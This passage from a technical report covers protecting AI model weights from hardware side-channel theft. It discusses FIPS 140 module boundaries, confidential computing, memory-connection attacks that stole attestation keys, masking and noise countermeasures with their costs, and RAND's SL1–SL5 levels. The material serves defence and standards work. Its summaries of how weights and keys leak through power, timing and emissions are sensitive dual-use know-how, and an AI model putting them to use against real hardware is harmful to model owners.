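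Suppose a developer takes 16 billion bits as the smallest useful copy of its model and is willing to leak 1% of that over five years. The limit is then 160 million bits in about 158 million seconds, or roughly one bit per second. If 1,000 accelerators run the model and an attacker might measure all of them, each could leak only a thousandth of a bit per second, or about 86 bits a day. That rate is negligible for the model but would expose an entire 256-bit key in three days.

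The calculation treats every bit as equally useful, although pruning research suggests otherwise. The 16 billion figure could also fall if compression improves, so the developer would need a wide safety margin.

Checking the bound would be harder than choosing it. A leakage test can show that measurements depend on the weights, but not how many bits an attacker would learn. A laboratory could calculate the most information the signal could theoretically carry, but this would probably be far more than any known attack extracts, and few accelerators would pass. Or it could estimate the rate from the best attacks available, but the estimate might be out of date as soon as someone published a better attack. The second approach seems more workable, if the certificate names the attacks the laboratory tried and expires soon enough for someone to repeat the work.

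## Where the protected boundary lies

A laboratory tests a cryptographic module at its boundary, and the vendor decides where that boundary lies. An accelerator vendor could draw it around a small security block inside the chip, around a whole rack of linked accelerators, or somewhere in between. The choice matters to the owner of the weights because a certificate provides no evidence about anything outside the boundary.

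### How a vendor draws the boundary

The boundary has to enclose all the hardware, software and firmware that performs the module's cryptography, but it doesn't have to match the product customers buy. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* gives the example of a server with a cryptographic card inside, where the card is the validated module. The server's main processor and memory are then outside the boundary, and the laboratory doesn't test them.

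Hardware modules come in single-chip and multi-chip forms, which Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, calls "embodiments". For a single chip, such as the one in a smart card, the boundary is usually the chip's package, which the laboratory examines for resistance to tampering. A multi-chip module can be a board that goes inside a larger machine or a complete device with its own case, and the laboratory examines the board's cover or the device's case. Certificates state the form. For example, NIST's *Certificate #4955* is for a Level 2 firmware module that runs on a "Multi-Chip Stand Alone" device.

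ISO/IEC 19790 also lets a vendor exclude components inside the boundary if it can show that they don't affect the module's security. This could be a serious loophole for weights, since a vendor might draw the boundary around a whole accelerator and then exclude the arithmetic units because they handle no keys, even though they handle weights. A buyer would have to check the exclusions as well as the boundary.

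### The security block inside the chip

Many large chips contain a small security block that stores keys, checks firmware before it runs and performs encryption. The CMVP calls this block a sub-chip cryptographic subsystem and lets a vendor validate it without validating the rest of the chip. Under guidance 2.3.B, the laboratory tests the block's functions and interfaces at its edge, but the physical security requirements apply to the whole chip because nobody can handle the block separately.

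In February 2026, NIST changed the guidance so that several of these blocks can share one certificate under certain conditions. That could help an accelerator vendor that uses one block to store keys and another to encrypt data. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* also describes a submission route, "Port Sub Chip", for moving a validated block to a different chip. The route suits products that change every year, because the vendor can keep the block and redesign everything around it. The laboratory would still have to repeat any leakage test on the new chip.

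On an accelerator, a boundary around the security block would contain the key that decrypts the weights, but usually not the weights themselves. If the block also decrypts the model as it loads, the weights pass through it once on their way to the accelerator's memory. The arithmetic units that use the weights from then on are outside the boundary.

An observer can't measure the block separately from the rest of the chip, because its power use and emissions mix with those of the arithmetic units. Those units can add a great deal of noise when they are working on a model, so a laboratory could pass a leaky block just because the chip around it was busy. The laboratory should test the block while the arithmetic units are idle, as they are when the accelerator starts up.

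### From the package to the room

Each wider boundary takes in more of the paths that carry weights and changes where an observer could measure without crossing it:

| Boundary | Weight paths inside | Where an observer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Security block | None, or only decryption as the model loads | The package and power connections of the whole chip |
| Chip package with its memory | From memory to the arithmetic units | The package surface, its power connections and the air nearby |
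| Board | Also the wiring to any memory outside the package | The board's power input, its connectors and the air nearby |
| Rack | Also the links between accelerators and from their host computers | The outside of the rack and the cables that leave it |
| Room | Also the storage and network equipment in the room | The far side of the walls and the cables that leave the room |

The package is the smallest boundary that contains the path the weights travel most often, at least on data center accelerators that have their memory in the same package. Suppose a model has 60 gigabytes of weights, its accelerator reads 3 terabytes per second from memory, and each step of writing an answer uses every weight. The accelerator then reads the whole model 50 times a second, or 180,000 times an hour. The link from the host computer might carry the same weights only once, when the model loads. Encrypting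 that link is worthwhile, but someone who wants many recordings of the same weights would learn far more from the memory and arithmetic units.

Consumer graphics cards have their memory chips on the board, outside the GPU package. A boundary at the package would leave the busiest data path, between the GPU and its memory, exposed, so for these cards the boundary should enclose the whole board.

Moving the boundary out to the board also makes a leakage test easier to pass. The board's power components smooth out rapid changes in the chip's power use, so less of the signal reaches the power input. An attacker who bypasses those components to measure closer to the chip crosses the boundary, so the physical security rules apply. But the hard coatings and sealed covers that protect some Level 3 modules would be difficult to fit to an accelerator board. An H100 can use around 700 watts, and its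 operator needs to remove that heat and reach the cooling equipment for repairs.

A rack boundary matters when a model is too large for one accelerator and its owner splits the weights among several. During inference, each accelerator mostly keeps its own share and sends intermediate results to the others. The links between accelerators carry weights when the owner loads or moves the model, and some training methods send weights over them continually. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a guide to protecting models and user data during inference, leaves the security of these links out of scope. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable nation-states, would require accelerators to encrypt everything they send over these links.

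If the boundary is the whole rack, the links become internal wiring, and the rack's case has to keep intruders away from them. This makes the module very complicated. NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, for example, contain compute trays and switch trays, and the switch trays run their own Linux-based operating system. A vendor would have to document the processors and software in every tray. Operators would also have to break the rack's tamper protection whenever they replaced a failed part.

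A boundary around the room would enclose all of this equipment, but FIPS 140 certifies products that a vendor can send to a laboratory. An evaluator would have to visit the room, and the result would apply only to that building. Government rules for shielded racks and rooms are a better starting point at this scale.

### Accelerators on the CMVP's lists

At least one data center accelerator, NVIDIA's H100, has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. It is number 5446, at Level 2, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The certificate probably dates from around the end of July 2026, because atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of validated modules, dates number 5445 to July 28. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists the H100 as under test from February 2024, nearly two and a half years earlier.

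Corsec's announcement doesn't give the H100's entry for non-invasive security. Whatever the entry is, it isn't evidence that a laboratory measured the chip's leakage. The module's name doesn't show where the boundary lies, so a buyer would have to read the security policy to find out whether the laboratory tested the whole GPU or mainly its cryptographic parts. Even a boundary around the whole GPU wouldn't make the weights a critical security parameter.

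Other entries are for security hardware in chips that can run neural networks or work alongside accelerators, and for blocks designed to go inside other chips:

| Module | Where it is used | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 Tensor Core GPU | NVIDIA data center accelerator | Certified | 2 |
| Vera PSC | NVIDIA server processor | In review on November 6, 2026 | Not listed |
| ASP coprocessor, "Strix Halo" | AMD processor with a built-in GPU | Certified in April 2026 | 1 |
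| Secure Key Store | Apple processors | In review | 2 overall, 3 for physical security |
| eHSM32 and eHSM64 | Marvell security blocks for other chips | In laboratory testing | 3, according to their names |

NVIDIA describes a PSC as an embedded security engine. The module for Vera entered the CMVP's queue on August 21, 2026, and reached the review stage in September, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026). On November 26, it was no longer among the named modules in NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). The CMVP may have certified it by then, or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it or asked for its name to be hidden.

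No GPU or TPU appeared by name in that queue or, two days later, on the list of modules in laboratory testing. Together, the two lists had 398 named entries and nine hidden ones, which could include an accelerator. Intel had modules in testing for several laptop processors that include a small neural-network accelerator, but the module names refer only to cryptography.

The Marvell entries are the most encouraging for a scheme with higher levels, because they suggest that a block inside a larger chip can aim for Level 3. However, they have been on the testing list since March 2024, and Level 3 doesn't yet require a leakage test.

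### How confidential computing protects weights

Accelerator vendors already offer a different way to protect weights from the machine's owner, called confidential computing. It keeps data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that other software, even the operating system, can't read. A developer can then run a model in someone else's data center without giving the staff there the weights.

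The protection has three parts. Isolation blocks other programs from the memory that holds the weights, and turns off debugging features that could reveal them. Encrypted transfer protects the weights on their way into the TEE. Attestation gives the developer signed proof of what hardware and firmware are running before they release any secrets.

*Confidential Inference Systems* describes an accelerator with its own TEE. Loading a model onto one works roughly as follows:

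1. The accelerator starts up and records measurements of its firmware, which are short codes that change if the firmware changes.
2. It signs the measurements with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.
4. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The encrypted weights travel to the accelerator, which decrypts them into its private memory and starts work.

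In the strictest version, only the accelerator can get the key, and the host computer passes along data it can't read. In another version, the host's processor also has a TEE, where it decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The developer then has to trust two TEEs instead of one.

Thiergart and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the host's TEE to isolate memory and check code. They would prefer the accelerator to control both, and cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does not require trusting the host processor.

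A FIPS certificate for the accelerator doesn't cover the host's encryption software, which is a separate cryptographic module with its own boundary. Some designs rely on that software to pass encrypted data between the host and the accelerator through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both can access. NVIDIA recommends a recent version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, because it makes this transfer faster.

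A developer renting accelerators in a distant data center can't easily tell whether they run the certified firmware version, but attestation could let the developer check by providing a signed measurement of the firmware. Attestation wouldn't reveal an antenna placed next to the chip, because passive observation changes nothing that the accelerator measures.

### What confidential computing leaves out

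Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that even inside a TEE, the weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and arithmetic units, because computing on encrypted numbers is not yet practical at this scale. Isolation prevents other software from reading the weights there, but it doesn't change the power the arithmetic units draw or the signals they emit.

Confidential computing does remove some side channels that software can observe. In confidential mode, the accelerator turns off its performance counters. Developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which records how a program uses the hardware, also stop working, according to NVIDIA's guide. This should help against attackers who share the machine, but it probably would not stop the AMX attack described earlier, which only required sending ordinary requests and timing the responses.

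Thiergart and colleagues say that "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks". A threat model is a vendor's account of which attackers a product should resist. Intel and AMD both responded to the 2025 memory attacks on server processors by saying that physical attacks of this kind were outside the scope of their protections.

Confidential computing gives accelerators some protection against an attacker with physical access. Encrypting the link from the host protects the weights from someone who taps the cable, as well as from hostile software. But isolation, encrypted transfer and attestation do not protect them against power or electromagnetic measurement.

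Thiergart and colleagues wrote about Blackwell, which NVIDIA announced in 2024, and later products may differ. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing which physical attacks the product is meant to resist, because a general claim of "confidential computing" doesn't specify them. The statement should separately address opening the package, tapping a connection and measuring from outside.

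The distinction matters most when the attacker is the data center operator. The main selling point of confidential computing is that a developer needn't trust the operator, who has unlimited time alone with the hardware. If the vendor excludes physical attacks from its threat model, the developer still has to trust the operator to guard the machines.

### The 2025 attacks on memory connections

In 2025, researchers defeated confidential computing on Intel and AMD server processors by attaching hardware to the connections between the processor and its memory. Although the processors encrypted the data crossing these connections, the researchers obtained protected secrets, including, in some cases, keys used to sign attestations.

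Losing such a key is worse than losing the data on one machine, because someone who has the key can make an unprotected computer appear to be a genuine TEE. A developer's key service might then release the weights to that computer. An accelerator that relies on the host's TEE shares this weakness even if nobody touches the accelerator.

These attacks are outside the FIPS 140 requirements on non-invasive attacks wherever the boundary lies. If the module includes both the processor and its memory, the attacker has touched a component inside the boundary, which falls under physical security. If the module is the processor alone, the connection to memory is outside the boundary, and the attacker is reading or changing data that has left the module. The standard then relies on the module's encryption to protect that data. Some of the attacks also altered data on the connection, which a non-invasive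 attack does not do.

An accelerator could therefore pass a perfect leakage test and still be vulnerable to this type of attack. Stronger memory encryption would not reduce leakage from the arithmetic units, so a scheme for protecting weights would need requirements for both leakage and memory encryption.

The attackers worked on memory modules that plug into a server's main board. An accelerator with its memory in the same package has no such socket, so an attacker would have to open the package to reach the wiring. This makes the weights harder to reach, but they could still be read. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection wherever sensitive data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, not just around the block that holds the keys.

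### A boundary that is testable or one that covers the weights

Today's tests fit the security block best because it performs standard cryptography, its secrets are ordinary keys, and the vendor can reuse it from one chip to the next. But the arithmetic on weights happens outside the block, so the weights could leak even if the block had no flaws.

A boundary wide enough to contain the weights raises the testing problems described earlier, which get worse as the boundary widens. If the boundary enclosed a rack, the laboratory would also have to deal with dozens of accelerators working at once, and very few laboratories could put the whole module on a bench.

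For data center accelerators, the package, including its memory, seems the best compromise for the boundary. It contains the unencrypted weights during inference and the units that compute with them, a single vendor is responsible for it, and a laboratory can measure it from outside. The laboratory would have to use a specified board and power supply. Links to other chips would be outside the boundary, so the scheme would have to require encryption on them.

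The vendor could still validate the security block separately. CMVP guidance added in July 2024 already covers modules embedded inside other modules. A similar arrangement could place a certified block inside a larger boundary, which another scheme would test for leakage of weights. The block's certificate would stay valid when the vendor updated the firmware that runs the arithmetic units. The two results would have to appear separately, or a vendor could label the whole accelerator "Level 3" when only the block had met that level.

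## Which mitigations carry over and what they cost

Cryptographic hardware has two main defenses against side channels. Masking splits each secret value into random shares, and hiding lowers the leaked signal or adds noise. Both can work for matrix arithmetic, and researchers have built small neural network accelerators that use them. Most of these accelerators need two to six times as much circuit area, time or energy as unprotected ones. Nobody appears to have published such a design for a large language model.

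### Masking a weight

For example, a chip can split a weight of 20 into two shares using arithmetic that wraps around after 255, so that 256 becomes 0. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as the first share. The second share is 20 − 200 = −180, which wraps around to 76. The two shares add up to 276, which wraps around to 20.

Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the weight is. The chip picks new shares every time it uses the weight, so averaging many recordings of one share reveals nothing about the weight.

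Suppose the chip has to multiply the weight by a known input of 3. It multiplies each share separately. The first gives 600, which wraps around to 88, and the second gives 228. These add up to 316, which wraps around to 60, the correct answer. The chip never handles the number 20 itself. Adding up many such products works the same way, so this part of a layer needs about twice the usual arithmetic, plus a supply of random numbers.

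Later layers need more computation. Their inputs depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the chip has to split the inputs as well as the weights. It must then multiply each share of the weight by each share of the input, which takes four multiplications instead of two with two shares, and nine with three. The chip also needs fresh random numbers to combine the results safely.

The non-linear steps between layers are harder still. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. On this hardware, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1. The result of 60 is positive, so ReLU should leave it unchanged. But if the chip applied ReLU to each share separately, 88 would stay the same and 228, which stands for −28, would become 0, so the shares would add up to 88 instead of 60.

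The sign depends on both shares together, and adding them would expose the secret. The chip instead works out the sign one bit at a time, usually after converting the numbers into Boolean shares, which combine through bitwise exclusive or instead of addition. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent explain in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* that arithmetic and bitwise logic are each efficient to mask alone, but masking is much less efficient when an algorithm alternates between them. A neural network alternates at nearly every layer. Lee and colleagues warn that the repeated conversion may add prohibitive overhead in large networks.

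Another problem is that many cryptographic algorithms use arithmetic that wraps around, but neural networks normally don't. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) found that without wrapping, the sign of a share leaks information. For example, if an 8-bit input is in the upper half of its range, subtracting a random number from it gives a positive result 75% of the time.

Floating-point numbers suit masking even less, because of rounding. In the 16-bit format described earlier, 8 + 0.002 is stored as 8, so adding a random share of 8 to a weight of 0.002 would erase the weight. A masked accelerator would probably have to use integers, but many language models work well with 8-bit integer weights.

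### Hiding the signal

The simplest form of hiding is to add noise. With ten times as much noise, an attacker needs a hundred times as many recordings. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes noise injection as simple and effective but energy-intensive.

A second approach keeps power use constant by pairing each logic gate with a complementary one, so that the amount of switching is the same whatever the data. MaskedNet used such gates for the leaky sign bit, but 40,000 recordings were still enough to tell the two signs apart. *BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) explains that the paired circuits must match almost perfectly, and that even a well-balanced design can leak to a probe held close to one part of the chip.

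The third approach is to shuffle the order of operations, so that an attacker doesn't know which weight is being used at a given moment in a recording. This suits processors that do one multiplication after another. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) say in *No TPU Left Behind* that shuffling is incompatible with GPUs and TPUs, which do many multiplications at once. Lee and colleagues describe a design that also randomizes which arithmetic unit performs each multiplication, but this would disrupt the fixed, planned order of data movement that gives large accelerators much of their speed.

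Shuffling also needs protection, because an attacker who can read the random order from the chip's emissions can undo it. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a shuffling algorithm designed to resist this. The digit-recognition experiment by Mikulec and colleagues showed that a shuffled program can stay near the threshold on Welch's t and still leak part of a weight.

Lower-overhead defenses have a poor record so far. One type approximates the network's calculation to reduce computation, and *Double Strike* (2026) describes how to break it.

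### Changing the secret

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) suggests that neural networks may be more vulnerable than cryptographic hardware because they have no equivalent of regular key changes. Masking partly makes up for this by changing the shares.

In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian and colleagues came closer to changing the weights by training several versions of each layer. The versions are roughly equally accurate, and each works with any version of the next layer. For each input, the device picks one version of each layer at random, so two layers with eight versions each give 64 possible networks. The team ran this on Google's Edge TPU without changing the hardware or firmware.

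With two versions of a small digit-recognition network and 100,000 recordings, the peak value of Welch's t fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the input dominates the signal. A stronger setting with eight versions, tested with only 20,000 recordings, brought most of the second layer below the threshold of 4.5, though the peak remained slightly above it. Because t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, that peak would have been about 10 with 100,000.

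According to the team's analysis, the method leaves the difference between the averages unchanged and only increases the variation around them. It is therefore a form of hiding. The versions also stay the same while the model is in use.

The method needs no new hardware, but it slows both inference and training. Inference took up to 5.6 times as long, and with eight versions each round of training took 30 times as long. Protecting just two layers of EfficientNet, the network from the BarraCUDA attack, made inference take 3.2 times as long and training 2.7 times as long. A company might accept this for a small model in a camera. For a frontier model, a 2.7-fold increase in training costs could mean well over a hundred million dollars.

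### Protected accelerators since 2019

MaskedNet was the first neural network hardware designed to resist power analysis. Like most of the designs that followed, it ran on an FPGA and recognized handwritten digits. Each weight was a single bit representing +1 or −1, so the hardware didn't need multipliers. MaskedNet split the inputs, rather than the weights, into shares, which still randomizes the sums an attacker would try to predict.

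BoMaNet, from the same team, masked every operation at the level of individual logic gates. Its masked adder took 100 clock cycles per addition, so the design rotated through 101 neurons, starting a new addition every cycle. This kept the network almost as fast as without masking, but storing the unfinished sums took up roughly two-thirds of the extra circuitry, while the masked adder took up less than a fifth.

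| Design | Network | Area | Time | Leakage results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly masked (MaskedNet, 2019) | 2.9 million one-bit weights | 2.7 times | 2.3 times | First-order attack failed with 100,000 recordings; second-order attack succeeded with 3,700 |
| Fully masked (BoMaNet, 2020) | 2.8 million one-bit weights | 5.9 times | 3.5% more | Passed a first-order leakage test with 2 million recordings, except while loading the input |
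| Fully masked with shuffling (2021) | Similar to BoMaNet | 4.7 to 5.4 times for area and time multiplied together, before shuffling | See area | Resisted second-order analysis with at least 3 million recordings |
| Several versions of each layer (2025) | Small digit network on an Edge TPU | No new hardware | Up to 5.6 times | Failed, with much lower t values in the second layer |

A first-order attack uses one measured value at a time, while a second-order attack combines information about both shares. The second-order attack in MaskedNet needed fewer recordings than the 10,000 that ISO/IEC 17825 allowed at Level 3 in 2016, but Welch's t-test can miss this kind of leakage. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, also notes this limitation. A scheme that accepts masking should therefore also require a second-order test.

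The 2021 study also included a masked adder that halved the product of area and time. Its leakage became detectable only after 270,000 recordings, so a laboratory that stopped at 100,000 could well have passed it.

BoMaNet shows that leakage testing is slow even for a tiny network. Each inference took 122 milliseconds and produced 15 million sample points. Collecting 2 million recordings took a week, seven times the limit for a single Level 4 test in the 2016 edition. The data filled 28 terabytes, and calculating one set of t values took three days on a high-end PC.

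Later designs tried to make masking more practical. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the neural network to use modular arithmetic, so that the shares no longer leak through their signs. According to Lee and colleagues, this requires significant changes to the network's algorithm. Other researchers have extended masking from one-bit weights to longer fixed-point numbers.

The best energy figures come from a chip that Lee and colleagues describe in their review. The chip uses three shares and restricts each weight to a power of two, so the hardware can multiply by shifting bits. Masking ordinary multiply-and-add circuits with three shares would have used 37.9 times as much energy. The restriction and careful circuit design cut this to 5.5 times, with 64% more area. The chip can detect heart arrhythmias and epileptic seizures with almost no loss of accuracy, but these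 tasks are far simpler than writing text.

Software can also apply masking on existing hardware. In *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (2022), Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues masked networks on small embedded devices. They proved that the masked operations were secure, both separately and in combination, and measured a slowdown of about two to five times.

Such proofs depend on assumptions about how the chip leaks. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a 2024 study in which masked neural networks leaked through heat. A laboratory should therefore measure a masked product even if its design comes with a proof.

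### The distance to a data center chip

BoMaNet runs at 24 megahertz and performs one masked addition per clock cycle, or 24 million a second. An H100 can perform around 500 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add steps a second, about 20 million times as many. The 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example, at 8 bits per weight, holds about 280,000 times as many bits as BoMaNet's network.

Masking at that speed would also require many random bits. BoMaNet's 20-bit adder uses three fresh random bits for each bit position, or 60 for every addition. At 500 trillion additions a second, the same design would need 30 quadrillion random bits a second. Newer masking methods reuse some random bits, but Lee and colleagues say the security trade-offs need more study.

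The extra area would also be a problem, because a data center accelerator is already about as large as the manufacturer can make it, whereas an FPGA with a tiny network may have space to spare. If each arithmetic unit became 5.9 times as large, only about a sixth as many would fit in the same space. Energy use matters just as much, because cooling already limits how fast these chips can run.

These comparisons are rough, and Lee and colleagues caution that the overheads of small designs may not carry over directly to large floating-point ones. An accelerator designed with masking from scratch might have lower overheads. Reading weights from memory also uses much of an accelerator's energy, and masking the arithmetic would not necessarily multiply that part. But Dubey and colleagues assume in BoMaNet that the weights are safe in memory and on their way to the arithmetic units, and a data center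 chip would have to protect that path too.

A company that adapts a public model could mask only the weights it adds, but it would have to continue masking through the later layers or accept some leakage where the masking stops. The results from the added weights feed into the rest of the network, and BoMaNet notes that recombining the shares at any point creates a leak there. Masking the added weights alone would take little energy. The smallest LoRA in the earlier comparison has about 3 million secret numbers, or 0.04% of the model's 8 billion weights, so even at 37.9 times the energy, masking them would add only about 1.4% to the energy used for arithmetic.

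### What attack researchers and vendors recommend

Researchers who publish attacks usually suggest defenses but seldom measure how well they work. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues say masking or shuffling could significantly hinder an attacker with a probe near the chip. Metal shielding is less useful against this attack because someone with unrestricted access can remove it. Kraken does not test any of these defenses.

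According to an AlphaGalileo press release, the ModelSpy team proposed electromagnetic interference and "computational obfuscation". The release gives no figures for their effect or cost. *Beyond Wireless Security* (2026) develops a similar idea for language models on small devices. The device multiplies random matrices of the same size as the model's, so an observer can't easily tell when it is doing real work. In a demonstration, the dummy work hid the peaks in a graph of how busy the device was. This is weak evidence about electromagnetic leakage, and even a perfect version would hide when the model runs but might not hide the values of its weights.

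The most useful measurement comes from the timing attack on AMX, the matrix unit in Intel's server processors. Because the leak appeared only after idle periods, Dizani and colleagues propose keeping the unit active, which Intel could do through an update. This would use 2.59% to 12.33% more power but also make AMX faster. They also considered masking, random delays and limits on the number of requests, and noted that each would slow the system or make it less responsive.

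No major vendor appears to sell an accelerator with masked arithmetic units, although vendors know about side channels. Intel researchers helped design MaskedNet and BoMaNet, and Google helped fund *No TPU Left Behind*. Vendors have said little about the problem in public beyond brief responses to attacks such as BarraCUDA.

### Whether large chips protect themselves

A large chip may already provide some of the protection that these designs add. An attacker targeting one weight also measures thousands of other arithmetic units at the same time. If their signals are unrelated to that weight, they act as noise. With 1,000 equally noisy units, the total noise is about 32 times that of one, so the attacker needs about 1,000 times as many recordings.

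The published attacks partly support this. Recovering a weight from a simple microcontroller took a few hundred recordings, while BarraCUDA needed up to 20 million on a small GPU. Parallel processing is probably one reason for the gap, though the studies also differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues add that attacks are harder when the attacker doesn't know how the chip schedules its work.

However, noise only raises the number of measurements an attacker needs, and an attacker can collect many from a popular model. The accelerator in the earlier example reads its whole model 50 times a second, so it uses each weight more than 4 million times a day.

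The units' signals are also partly related. Horvath and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's GPUs run calculations in groups of 32, and those in a group often use the same weights. When the team analyzed a whole group together, some of the apparent noise became useful signal. This is partly why Kraken needed fewer recordings than BarraCUDA, even though tensor cores do more work in parallel.

In MaskedNet, an earlier example, the unprotected version performed up to 1,024 additions at once, but one attack on it succeeded with 200 recordings and another with roughly 40,000. The FPGA board was designed for clean measurements, so measurements from a commercial chip would be noisier.

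The leakage tests on the RTX 4090 suggest the same, because the card processed 32 inputs at once in one test and 128 in another. But every input in a batch was identical, which probably made the weight's effect easier to see than it would be in a data center that mixes requests from many users.

Noise from parallel work therefore provides real protection, but nobody designed it or guarantees how much there is. The amount varies with the workload, which an attacker who can send requests may be able to influence.

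Noise protects a chip more when combined with masking. If the noise power rises tenfold, an attacker needs about 10 times as many recordings against an unprotected chip, but about 100 times as many against one masked with two shares. MaskedNet's second-order weakness might therefore matter less on a large, noisy chip, but testing this would require building a masked accelerator of that size.

### What a Level 3 requirement could demand today

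A requirement modeled on Level 3 should include only defenses that vendors can build at a reasonable cost and laboratories can test. Fixed timing is the clearest case. An accelerator's running time should not depend on secret weight values, whether the chip has been idle or busy. Lee and colleagues say that accelerators already perform most operations in a fixed number of cycles, and the AMX fix suggests that correcting an exception can be fairly cheap. Vendors whose accelerators skip multiplications by zero to save time would need to let customers turn this feature off.

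Restricting access to power readings is also practical. An earlier attack, Platypus, used energy measurements that Intel's processors exposed to software, and Intel responded by limiting access to them. An accelerator could similarly withhold detailed power and performance data from anyone who shares the machine. A laboratory could check this without special measuring equipment.

The requirement could also include masking in the security block that decrypts the weights. Engineers have worked with masked AES for more than 20 years, and the block is small enough that even a sixfold increase in its size would add little to the cost of the chip. The laboratory could test the masking with ISO/IEC 17825 and a second-order test.

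It is also reasonable to require metal shielding around the computer or rack where an attacker might get an antenna nearby but can't open the equipment. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, shielding takes up space and costs money but has minimal effect on speed. The requirement should set a limit on emissions outside the case and leave the choice of materials to the vendor.

Masked arithmetic is realistic only for small models, such as those in medical devices or cameras, where a company might accept a chip that uses five times as much energy. Nobody has built a data center accelerator with masked arithmetic, so requiring it would demand a product that doesn't exist. For these chips, the laboratory could instead report how many recordings it needed to detect the influence of the weights while the chip ran no other work. If a vendor later added masking or noise, customers could see how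 much that number had risen.

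## Security levels written for model weights

FIPS levels describe the features of a device, such as a hard casing or a documented defense against power analysis. Security levels written for AI are defined by the attacker they are meant to stop, and they cover a whole organization, including its staff, networks and buildings. The upper levels address the risk of hardware leakage mainly by shielding rooms and racks, not by testing accelerators.

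### Levels set by the attacker

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop attackers with a given skill and resources, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against side channels and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None specifically |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | None specifically |
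| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | None specifically, but staff search the premises for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Protection against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Advanced measures, such as added noise and time delays |

To assign each defense to a security level, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each type of attacker. It generally put a defense at the lowest level where the attackers scored above 1 for the matching attack, then adjusted the result after further consultation.

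FIPS 140 levels and RAND's security levels can't be converted into each other. A developer could keep its keys in Level 4 modules and still fall short of SL1 because its employees share accounts. SL4 does indirectly require FIPS validation, because it includes the controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest set of federal requirements for cloud services, and FedRAMP requires validated cryptography.

A laboratory can check a casing or measure leakage without knowing who will attack the product, which is why products can be certified under FIPS 140. RAND's levels specify which attackers a developer's defenses are meant to stop, but nobody can test directly whether a company would withstand a foreign intelligence service. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

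### Side channels in RAND's levels

RAND lists side-channel attacks, including TEMPEST attacks on emissions, alongside wiretaps and break-ins to networks with no outside connection. It also lists power and timing attacks under a separate method, defeating the physical protection of devices such as hardware security modules. RAND thinks probably only large organizations develop the skills to defeat that protection.

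According to RAND, many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are large and the channel is slow. RAND warns that an attacker could instead steal a key that decrypts the weights. It cites researchers who used about $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

The attacks published since then have recovered only small parts of models, which fits this view. If keys are the main target, the masked security block described earlier is more worthwhile than masked arithmetic units.

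RAND's experts disagreed widely about side-channel attacks, more than about most other attack methods. The decision to introduce protection against them at SL4 is therefore an informed judgment that a few good measurements on data center hardware could change.

Under SL4, devices that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall that borders an untrusted space. Staff can't bring phones or laptops near the devices. These simple measures don't require a different accelerator, but they rule out any cloud service that doesn't give the developer's hardware its own room.

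SL5 also requires constant inference time, so that an attacker learns nothing from how long a model takes to answer. This would help against attacks like the one on Intel's AMX unit, but it could make a service much slower, because every answer would have to take as long as the slowest one.

### A hardware security module for weights

RAND gives developers two ways to store weights at SL5. They can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, which roughly means protecting the building, or use a new type of hardware security module designed for AI, which is closer to protecting the device.

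The proposed module would hold the weights themselves, not just the key that decrypts them. It would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. RAND compares this with the private keys that underpin secure websites, which serve huge numbers of people without leaving their modules. RAND considers this approach far more robust than its other suggestions because nobody, including the developer's own staff, could read the weights.

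RAND wants the module's enclosure to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard's highest level is Level 4. RAND may have meant that level. Even a Level 4 certificate would cover tampering but not leakage. RAND adds that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance.

Such a module would also have to be an accelerator, or many accelerators, to run a large model at a useful speed, so it would have the problems described earlier with boundaries, repeatable measurements and frequent new hardware. In 2024, RAND said the industry still had to develop this kind of module.

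### The SL5 Standard

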